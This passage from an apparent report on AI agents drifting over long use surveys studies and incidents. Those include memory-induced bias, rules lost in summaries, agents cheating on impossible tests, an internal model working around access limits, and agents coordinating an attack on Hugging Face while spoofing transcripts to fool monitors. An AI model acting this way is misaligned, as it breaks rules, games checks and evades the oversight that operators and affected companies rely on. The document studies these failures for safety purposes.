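Notes can also bias an agent's judgement. In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, some users described a loss, such as the death of a pet, and asked for kindness. Others complained that uncritical feedback had left errors in their work. The agents wrote notes about these conversations and later assessed the users' work. With a note about kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%, and missed 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%. Notes about the need for criticism had the opposite effect. Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. The test contained only 40 sound arguments, but all five Claude models changed in the same direction.

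Preferences from a user's private life can also affect how an agent does professional work. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied the settings an agent chooses when it uses a tool. In one example, an imagined user likes to skim novels. When the agent merges a large product catalogue for that user, it may set the validation mode to "quick" even though the job calls for "comprehensive".

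The researchers built 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five traits (such as impatience or thrift) and seven professional fields. They ran eight models five times in each of three conditions: with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that displayed the trait. The degradation rate is the share of critical settings that were worse than with no memories, so an order with four critical settings, two of them worse, scores 0.5. Neutral memories produced rates of 0.05 to 0.12, and memories displaying the trait produced rates of 0.38 to 0.83.

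These are worst-case figures, because Dabas and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise each scenario to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Part of the effect came from shared vocabulary. For instance, a memory about economy flights can make a model more likely to choose a setting called "economy". When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios so that no words matched in this way, 85% of the excess degradation remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

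They also scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 10% as vulnerable. In samples of 50 from each group, they could induce drift in 42 of the flagged tools and three of the others. If the unflagged sample is representative, the scanner missed more than 300 vulnerable tools, though an estimate based on three cases is very rough. The hospital could avoid the problem for its most important settings by fixing their values in the ordering software, so that the model never chooses them.

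### Copying past cases, including their mistakes

The more closely a new task resembles one stored in an agent's memory, the more closely the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this "experience following" in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. It helps when the stored output was right, but when it was wrong, the agent repeats the error, stores the result and has two bad precedents the next time. NELL's mistake about cookies spread in much the same way.

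Xiong and colleagues tested an agent that answers questions about patient records, one that plans a car's path and one that identifies attacks on a network. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o mini. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| How the agent kept its cases | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a fixed starting set | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
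| Added every case | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Added cases that an automatic judge approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Added cases that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| Did the same, and deleted cases that proved unhelpful | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that learned nothing, while strict selection more than doubled accuracy on patient records. With a stricter deletion rule, the patient-records agent got 42.9% right with only 248 stored cases, compared with 13.0% with 2,411 unselected cases.

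The strict check represented a human reviewer who never makes mistakes, which few hospitals have. When the automatic judge also decided what to delete, accuracy fell from 37.0% to 34.0% in driving and from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks. The judge's accuracy limits how well selection works, which is another reason to keep a source of correct answers outside the system.

Growing memories don't always make agents worse, even over long series of tasks. In the tests reported in *MemGuard* (2026), agents using a memory system called ReasoningBank gradually overtook agents with no memory. A system that also stored the results of checks on its memories did better still, especially late in the series.

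### When the agent learns the wrong measure of success

An agent can learn bad behaviour from accurate records if the feedback in them rewards the wrong thing. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call unintended, harmful change in a self-improving agent "misevolution". They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a memory of past actions and the feedback on them. In a medical case, reassurance had worked well before, so the agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. The seven models never behaved unsafely without the memories, but did so 71.8% of the time on average when given them. Telling the models to treat memories as references instead of rules reduced this to 51.4%.

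The researchers wrote those histories themselves, so the result can't show how often an agent would acquire such habits in ordinary use. In a smaller simulation by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent built up its own history over 100 rounds with users, answering ten test questions every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. At round 60 its safety collapsed, though ten questions are too few to measure precisely by how much. An annual test would show the hospital that its assistant had changed, but not that a single rating was responsible.

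Shao and colleagues' most striking result comes from a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, which worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from them. With those strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%. It didn't carry out all the requests it failed to refuse, but its rate of successful harmful responses rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The same instruction about references raised refusals to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss. The result comes from one model, and the comparison was between some memory and none, so it can't separate the effect of these particular strategies from the effect of placing a lot of programming text before a harmful request.

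Changes to the harness can have similar results. Shao and colleagues used software to search for the arrangement of model calls that scored best on programming problems. The search selected an arrangement that generated three answers and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, because the combining step favoured detailed answers even when the detail was harmful. Adding a safety reminder raised refusals only to 13.1%. An engineer reviewing the new arrangement would probably not have noticed a problem.

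A habit can also be right when an agent acquires it and wrong later. Liang and colleagues had agents repair outdated software tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works. The code was correct and the agents couldn't edit it, so changing the tests was the right repair. After ten such jobs, the agents faced 348 problems from ImpossibleBench, in which the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 29% of them without its notes and 74% with them. Within the Sonnet and Opus families, the increase was larger for stronger models, but the notes barely affected Claude Fable 5.

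### Rules that disappear from summaries

In AgingBench, a summary lost a user's favourite cosmetics brand, and it could as easily have lost a rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is forbidden to send e-mail outside its company and refuses to forward a contract to an outside lawyer. The harness then compacts the conversation into a summary that leaves out the rule. When the user asks again, the agent sends the contract.

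Chen ran nine tasks of this kind three times on each of seven models. No agent broke a rule while the whole conversation was visible. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of 189 runs. The study's full set of 1,323 runs covers seven conditions, some of them deliberate attacks. A larger repeat with five models found that the rate rose by 37 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 31 to 43.

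The rate varied widely by model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rule in 59% of runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4% and GLM-5.1 in none. To find out why, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent broke the rule, with each figure based on 15 runs.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
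|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM's good record depended largely on its own summaries. When it acted on DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule about half the time. So if the hospital changed only the model that summarises its assistant's history, the assistant's conduct could change.

Compaction raised violations by 50 points for local rules, meaning those an organisation had set itself, such as a spending limit. The increase was only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models have usually learned those norms in training and don't need the reminder. Most of what the hospital would want its assistant to remember, including the rule about the pharmacist, is at least partly local.

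When Chen copied the rule back word for word after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, violations returned to zero. Rules in the system message, the standing text that compaction leaves alone, also survived. Copying rules back would be harder to sustain for twenty years. A thousand rules of that length would take up 47,000 tokens, and someone would have to decide which sentences count as rules and when each one expires. If the hospital had preserved the glove permission this way in 2029, it would still be in force.

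Chen kept the summaries very short and followed every compaction with a forbidden request, so the 30% isn't an estimate of how often agents break rules in real use. The violation rate was 7% when summaries were limited to 300 words and 28% when they were limited to 15. Most of the tests also cover only a single compaction, and they check only whether the rule survived. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that memory maintenance can also change whom a memory is attributed to and what it permits. For example, a supplier's suggestion could become a manager's instruction.

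### Goals that the agent can still read

An agent may also abandon a goal that is in plain view. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio, with a goal such as minimising the emissions of the companies in it. The agent then received news articles and e-mails from stakeholders in favour of profit, but was never ordered to change its goal. The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

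Four models from 2024 all drifted. After 30 rounds with a plainly stated goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to reduce emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. Explicitly telling them to pursue only that goal almost eliminated the drift.

Agents had more trouble when they had to follow an opposing goal for a while and then return to the original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds on the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly after 64 rounds, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to keep investments they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones. In the hospital, the equivalent would be an assistant that places no new orders with a banned supplier but leaves the standing orders running.

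Distance from the original instruction does not seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with an equal length of one repeated token, most agents drifted much less. When they kept the phase but turned the agent's own replies into nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents imitate their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations used to support this explanation were not statistically significant.

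Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found practically no drift over 30 rounds of pressure in GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several others. They then had these models take over a portfolio that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and across all the experiments only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. The inherited history in the pressure test came from a single run, so other histories might have had more or less influence. A hospital that replaces its model every year would repeat this kind of handover each time. A new model could pass all the vendor's tests and then pick up its predecessor's habits from the history it receives.

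Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 rounds. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3 and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, though Sonnet usually switched when it could reason at length first. An assistant with years of history might likewise keep to its old goal after the hospital gives it new instructions.

Whether drift is bad depends on the goal. In one of Menon and colleagues' simulations, an emergency department tells the agent to put insured patients first, while events push it to treat the most severely ill. Departing from the instructions counts as drift, but many people would prefer it. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* describes a similar test, in which the agent is told to save time by skipping a security check but the code contains comments in favour of security. By the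 ninth of 12 requests, GPT-5 mini was violating its instructions in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely did so, but Grok abandoned an instruction to protect users' privacy in a different test.

### A simulated fall of 42%

None of these experiments lasted nearly as long as a working life. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects changes over periods equivalent to 3 to 18 months, including a 42% fall in the rate at which teams of agents complete their tasks. Rath simulated 847 workflows using modelled behaviour for systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and did not observe real agents at work.

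The 42% is also a relative figure. Success was 87.3% in workflows that had stayed stable and 50.6% in those that had drifted badly, a gap of 36.7 percentage points. This gap isn't the average effect of long use. Rath sorted the workflows with an index that counts human interventions, so the reported tripling of interventions among drifted workflows is partly true by definition.

Drift speeds up in the simulation. The stability index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100 and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. If real agents behaved like this, the hospital's assistant would do worse than under any of the drift curves discussed earlier. But the curve follows from how Rath built the simulation, and the small error margins show only that the simulation produces it reliably. The index could still be useful, since a hospital could calculate parts of it, such as changes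 in how often its assistant uses each tool, from real logs.

### When learning changes the weights

Changes to a network's weights are harder to undo than changes to stored text, and they bring two problems that researchers knew about long before language models. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on new material changes the weights that earlier skills depended on, so the network loses those skills. Loss of plasticity means the network becomes worse at learning anything new.

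Over twenty years, an assistant that suffered from forgetting might learn a new supplier's ordering system and lose its skill with an old one. An assistant that lost plasticity might keep using the old system well but need more and more practice to master each new one. Dohare and colleagues, in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), trained standard networks on one task after another until they learned no better than shallow networks. Continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units preserved the ability to learn. Their networks were far smaller than today's language models, so the result shows that the problem exists but not how quickly it would affect the hospital's assistant.

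A model's habit of refusing harmful requests is stored in its weights, so further training can weaken it. Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2024) that even harmless training data can have this effect. Further training can also cause a broader change called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming.

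A system that runs for a long time would be more likely to train on material from its own work. Shao and colleagues examined models that set themselves programming problems and learned from trying to solve them. All of these models became less safe, although the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers tested two models every ten steps over 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually, rather than collapsing suddenly as it did in the customer-service agent. Another agent that had trained itself to operate a computer began to click on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

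Most of these models were small, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and several were base models, which have had little or no training in refusing requests, so they may be a poor guide to how a carefully trained commercial model would behave. Clymer and colleagues' result for Llama 3 70B also showed that harmless training does not always cause harm.

Shao and colleagues tried to repair one of the self-trained models with a short round of safety training. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. They applied the correction only once, after the model had become less safe, so the result can't show whether regular correction would keep up with a system that went on training itself for years.

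## Observations of AI systems in use for weeks and months

A few operators have kept AI agents working among real customers and colleagues for weeks or months and published what happened. In these settings, nobody can hold most conditions steady and vary one, as researchers can in an experiment. Most of the detailed accounts involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how well AI systems can run businesses. Since 2025, it has been setting up shops for Anthropic's models to manage.

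### Project Vend: an office shop

In the first phase of Project Vend, an agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic let its Claude AI model run a vending machine* (2025), the phase lasted a month and used a single model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so the agent kept notes on information such as its balance and expected cash flow.

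The shop lost money, partly because Claudius kept giving discounts. An employee questioned the point of a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when they made up nearly all of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, but also lists learning and memory as substantial problems. Better notes would help if Claudius never recorded its decision, but not if it read the decision and gave in anyway.

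On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who did not exist. After a real employee pointed this out, Claudius claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods. It returned to normal after working out that the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, at which Anthropic's security staff explained that somebody had modified it as an April Fool's joke to believe it was a person. Anthropic does not understand what triggered the episode and is not sure how the agent recovered.

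An auditor who had only the agent's notes twenty years later would see the invented meeting as a plausible explanation for the odd messages. Correcting that mistake would take a record that the agent didn't write.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in its second phase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Claudius opened branches in New York and London. But by then the system was very different. Anthropic and Andon Labs had replaced the model twice, first with Sonnet 4.0 and then with Sonnet 4.5. They had rewritten the instructions, added software that tracked customers and showed what each item had cost, and given Claudius a web browser. They had also added two agents, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a merchandise designer called Clothius. There was no clear boundary between the phases, because the engineers kept altering the system throughout.

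Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. This is plausible, and the people who reported it saw the shop's daily business, but the changes overlapped too much for anyone to measure the effect of this one.

After the chief executive, Seymour Cash, arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80%. But it also tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Someone tracking only discounts would have judged it a success, whereas Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive. Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, which illustrates the problem with using copies of a system to check one another.

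Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the setups from both phases. They manipulated the agent into giving away its entire inventory, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The summary doesn't separate the two setups, so it doesn't show whether the second was harder to exploit. It suggests that the good results in Anthropic's office depended partly on who the customers were.

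### Vending-Bench: the same job in simulation

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, had already simulated the job in *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a model runs an imaginary vending machine, starting with $500. Every run starts from the same position, so researchers can repeat the test as often as they like. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, but its worst run ended with $476. The human baseline, from one person, was $844. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that later models earned thousands of dollars on average but still varied from run to run.

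Some runs collapsed, for example after the model misunderstood when a delivery would arrive. IntuitionLabs associates these "meltdowns" with long contexts, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between when the runs collapsed and when the model's context filled up. This suggests that running out of space for the history did not cause the collapses.

Runs of one model from the same starting position can end with anything from $476 to well over $2,200, so the history of a single real shop is weak evidence about how the next one would turn out.

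### Andon Market: a handbook that stopped having any effect

On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock and hired staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder, Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before hiring one of the workers. Under its rules, three late arrivals without notice within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and repeated lateness after that would lead to dismissal.

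The worker was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna formally recorded six of these and let the other 11 pass. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, adds that Luna issued warnings and arranged training for months without taking stronger action. Eventually Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

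Luna wrote itself a handbook of standing instructions and then worked for months without following them. The handbook was still in memory, because Luna could find it when told to look. In AgingBench's terms, this was probably a retrieval fault, so an auditor who compared old and new copies of the handbook could have found nothing wrong. Andon Labs' explanation is that today's agents follow direct instructions but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting unprompted. The company had a separate system that compared Luna's behaviour with its standing instructions and alerted staff to violations, but it may not have covered the handbook because Luna had written it.

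Luna made mistakes from the start. *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (SFist, 2026) reports that it forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, also made mistakes early on. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove during its first week of managing stock. Faults present in the first week aren't drift. Finding out whether they became more common would require a weekly count, and these accounts contain only the memorable ones.

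The model behind Luna also changed, and the published accounts disagree about when. Luna began on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Stan's article on the dismissal gives the same model. But NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* quotes a statement from Andon Labs that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. The company's own statement is the better source. By July, Luna was on Claude Fable 5, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). That month an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged it as "no issue". Luna therefore excused lateness on more than one model, which is some reason to suspect its memory or instructions. It isn't a strong reason, because Anthropic trained all three models and they may share the eagerness to please that caused trouble in Project Vend.

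Andon Labs made one useful comparison by replaying the dismissal scenario on seven models. It says most of them would have decided as Luna did. This suggests that the choice of model mattered little once somebody had raised the question. The comparison can't explain what happened in the preceding months, when nobody had raised it.

The shop's finances are also hard to interpret. Its bank balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, NDTV reports. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Five months of rent comes to $37,500, which would explain nearly all of the fall if Luna's account paid it, so the fall may not mean that Luna managed the shop badly. But an employee who spoke to Pirate Wires (2026), one of only a few people who have worked for Luna, blamed it for failing to run the shop profitably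 and described it as a supervisor who was "a damn near non-entity".

Nearly everything known about Luna's decisions comes from Andon Labs, often through journalists repeating the same blog post. The company has been open about the episode's limits, including its own prompting. But it benefits from the attention, and in September it announced that it was opening up its platform. Its accounts are best treated as leads for researchers to test.

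### The AI Village

The organisation AI Digest started the AI Village in April 2025. It has several agents, which run on models from competing companies and each have their own computer. They work towards shared goals in a group chat that the public can watch, and their notes carry over from one day to the next. Their first goal was to raise money for charity, and they raised about $2,000.

The public record lets outsiders check the operators' stories, which is an advantage over a private shop. But it has the same weakness as Project Vend as a record of drift, because AI Digest added new models as companies released them and regularly changed the goal. An agent that raised money one month and sold T-shirts in another might have done better at the second task because of its notes, or because selling T-shirts is easier.

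### Problems that appeared only in long runs

In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* on failures that came to light because an internal model worked for a long time without stopping. The model was designed to pursue a single problem for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's usual tests had not captured. Earlier models would stop when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round it.

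On one occasion, the model had instructions to post its results only inside the company, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them publicly. It followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, so it would have passed a test that ended after half an hour.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can lead to a result that nobody would approve. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This fits the experiments in which summaries dropped rules, but OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't identify the mechanism.

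To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replays were inexact because the model's choices are partly random and OpenAI couldn't perfectly reconstruct the original conditions. A replay may therefore have gone well because the safeguards worked, or only because the model didn't try the same thing again. This account comes from OpenAI alone, whereas outside investigators later examined the records of a different incident, the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

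A failure that first appears late in a run may not be due to drift. Suppose the hospital's assistant has a constant 1 in 10,000 chance per session of finding a way past an approval rule. A trial of 200 sessions would have only a 2% chance of revealing the problem. Over 7,305 sessions, the chance of at least one such failure is about 52%, calculated the same way as for lost facts. If the first failure happened in 2039, the hospital would probably conclude that its assistant had deteriorated with age, even though the chance of failure had not changed since the first day.

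### Why a fall in month five has no single explanation

Suppose the assistant gets 95% of orders delivered on time from January to April, and 88% in May. In May the vendor installed a new model, software condensed the assistant's notes from the winter, a new ward manager started sending in requests late in the day, and a strike closed a port. Any one of these changes could explain the drop of seven percentage points, and the new model could have improved on-time delivery while the other three made it worse.

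The hospital doesn't know what an unchanged assistant would have achieved in May with the same requests and the same strike. If the figure were 89%, changes in the assistant would account for only one point of the seven-point drop, whereas at 95% they would account for all of it. None of the shops had an unchanged copy to compare against. A hospital that wanted one would have to set it up before May so that it could run during the strike.

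The same difficulty applies to improvements. Claudius gave fewer discounts after the chief executive arrived, but Anthropic also credits better instructions and acknowledges that its staff had begun to tire of asking for them. Operators are also most likely to step in after a bad spell, and an unusually bad month would often be followed by a better one even if they did nothing. Running an agent for longer doesn't solve any of this, because the model, the users and the task have more time to change together.

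### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

Researchers can remove some of these causes by asking two versions of a model the same questions, without involving users. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), when many users suspected that ChatGPT was getting worse. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, on tasks that included mathematics, programming and sensitive questions.

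The result that attracted most attention was that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model could therefore drop from 100% to zero by switching from always answering "prime" to always answering "not prime", with no change in mathematical ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised the test to include equal numbers of primes and non-primes. On this version, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what a model would get by always giving the same answer. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when told to.

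The programming result had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun putting formatting marks around its code, although the researchers had instructed it to give only the code. When they removed the marks, 70% of its answers passed, so it had become better at writing programs but worse at following that instruction.

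Critics were right that the first version of the study showed little about ability, but the change in behaviour was real for anyone who depended on the model. Hospital ordering software that required bare code would have stopped working in June, even though the code inside the marks was better than before. The study also shows that a repeated test needs questions with varied answers, and that someone should keep the full replies as well as the scores.

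Chen, Zaharia and Zou could make their comparison because OpenAI offered dated versions of its models. A customer can stay on a dated version until the vendor withdraws it, but has to trust that the vendor doesn't change the model behind the name. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a way to check for such changes in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They collected many replies from a hosted model and tested statistically whether these could have come from the same distribution as replies from a reference copy. Of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 failed the test. The researchers had reference copies because Meta publishes the weights of those models. The hospital would have no such copy of a Claude or GPT model, so it could only compare the model's current replies with replies it had saved earlier.

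## Investigations that worked back from records to causes

Investigators can compare old and new replies to show that a system has changed, but to find out why, they have to work backwards from whatever records exist. In 2026, outside researchers reconstructed an attack by hundreds of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI also traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to a reward used in training. The longest case concerns the British Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, which is not an AI but has been in use since about 1999. It took a group lawsuit to establish that Horizon's records could be wrong.

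### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible as set. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

Connecting the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI required records from both companies. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files on 20 July, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Both investigations also found the same OpenAI server name and the same outside storage account that the agents had used.

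On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff linked it to agents using an improvised message board during the same test. The on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. People had looked at the relevant record but hadn't recognised how serious it was.

OpenAI then invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, drew on more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

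### Checking that the records were complete

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI later found six. Most of the relevant activity was therefore missing from the transcripts.

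OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. This time the researchers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and the likely source of six more. Given the sample size, this suggests that between about 95% and nearly 100% of the messages came from agents in the collection.

The hospital could run the same check by picking 100 old orders and trying to trace each one to the session that placed it. But the check uses only surviving records, so it can't detect deletions. By 19 July, the agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete messages and fail. They think it unlikely that the copy was materially altered, but they can't rule it out.

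More complete records also helped the researchers correct a misreading. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually a major coordinator's. An auditor who found an unfamiliar abbreviation in the hospital assistant's notes from 2029 could make the same mistake, and by 2046 there might be nobody left to correct it.

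The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate start and end times. The researchers estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. If an agent saw the time at 14:00 and again ten steps later at 14:10, they dated the fourth step to 14:04. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours, and the test is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches where an agent rarely saw a clock.

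### What the agents wanted

After Hugging Face published its analysis in July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched the company's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

In their explanation, the agents already had a way to produce correct answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Someone who saw only the agents' actions would have had little reason to suspect that they were stealing data to learn about the scorer, since this looks much like stealing data to find answers.

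To measure the motives, the researchers had a language model classify the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. Both motives were clearly common, but the 60–30 split is much less certain, because the researchers had no time to check the classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

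All of this also assumes that the reasoning an agent writes down is what led to its action. One way to test this is to tell an agent that the scorer doesn't read transcripts, run it again from the same point and see whether it still joins the attack. The researchers couldn't do this with the model that powered about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access after the incident. That was a sensible safety measure, but it meant the researchers could only study records of what the model had already done.

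The evidence for coordination is stronger because the researchers could trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them. While the main coordinator was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

### Altered transcripts and unreliable readers

Agents had developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained clear examples. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". These examples were small, obvious tests. The search that found them missed other known cases, so the true number is probably higher.

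OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts conflict unless those logs are separate from the transcripts the researchers read. Wijk and colleagues' account is more convincing on this point because it identifies specific outputs that the agents changed.

The researchers had to rely on AI for most of the reading, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run analysis agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had put a harmless-looking label on a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no specific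 case of the model lying to them, but they doubt they would have noticed.

OpenAI also controlled the terms of the investigation. It agreed on seven questions with the researchers, could remove any non-public information from their report, and limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment, and the report marks where OpenAI removed something important. A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* still called the terms extremely restrictive, and wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents.

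### Looking for the cause in training

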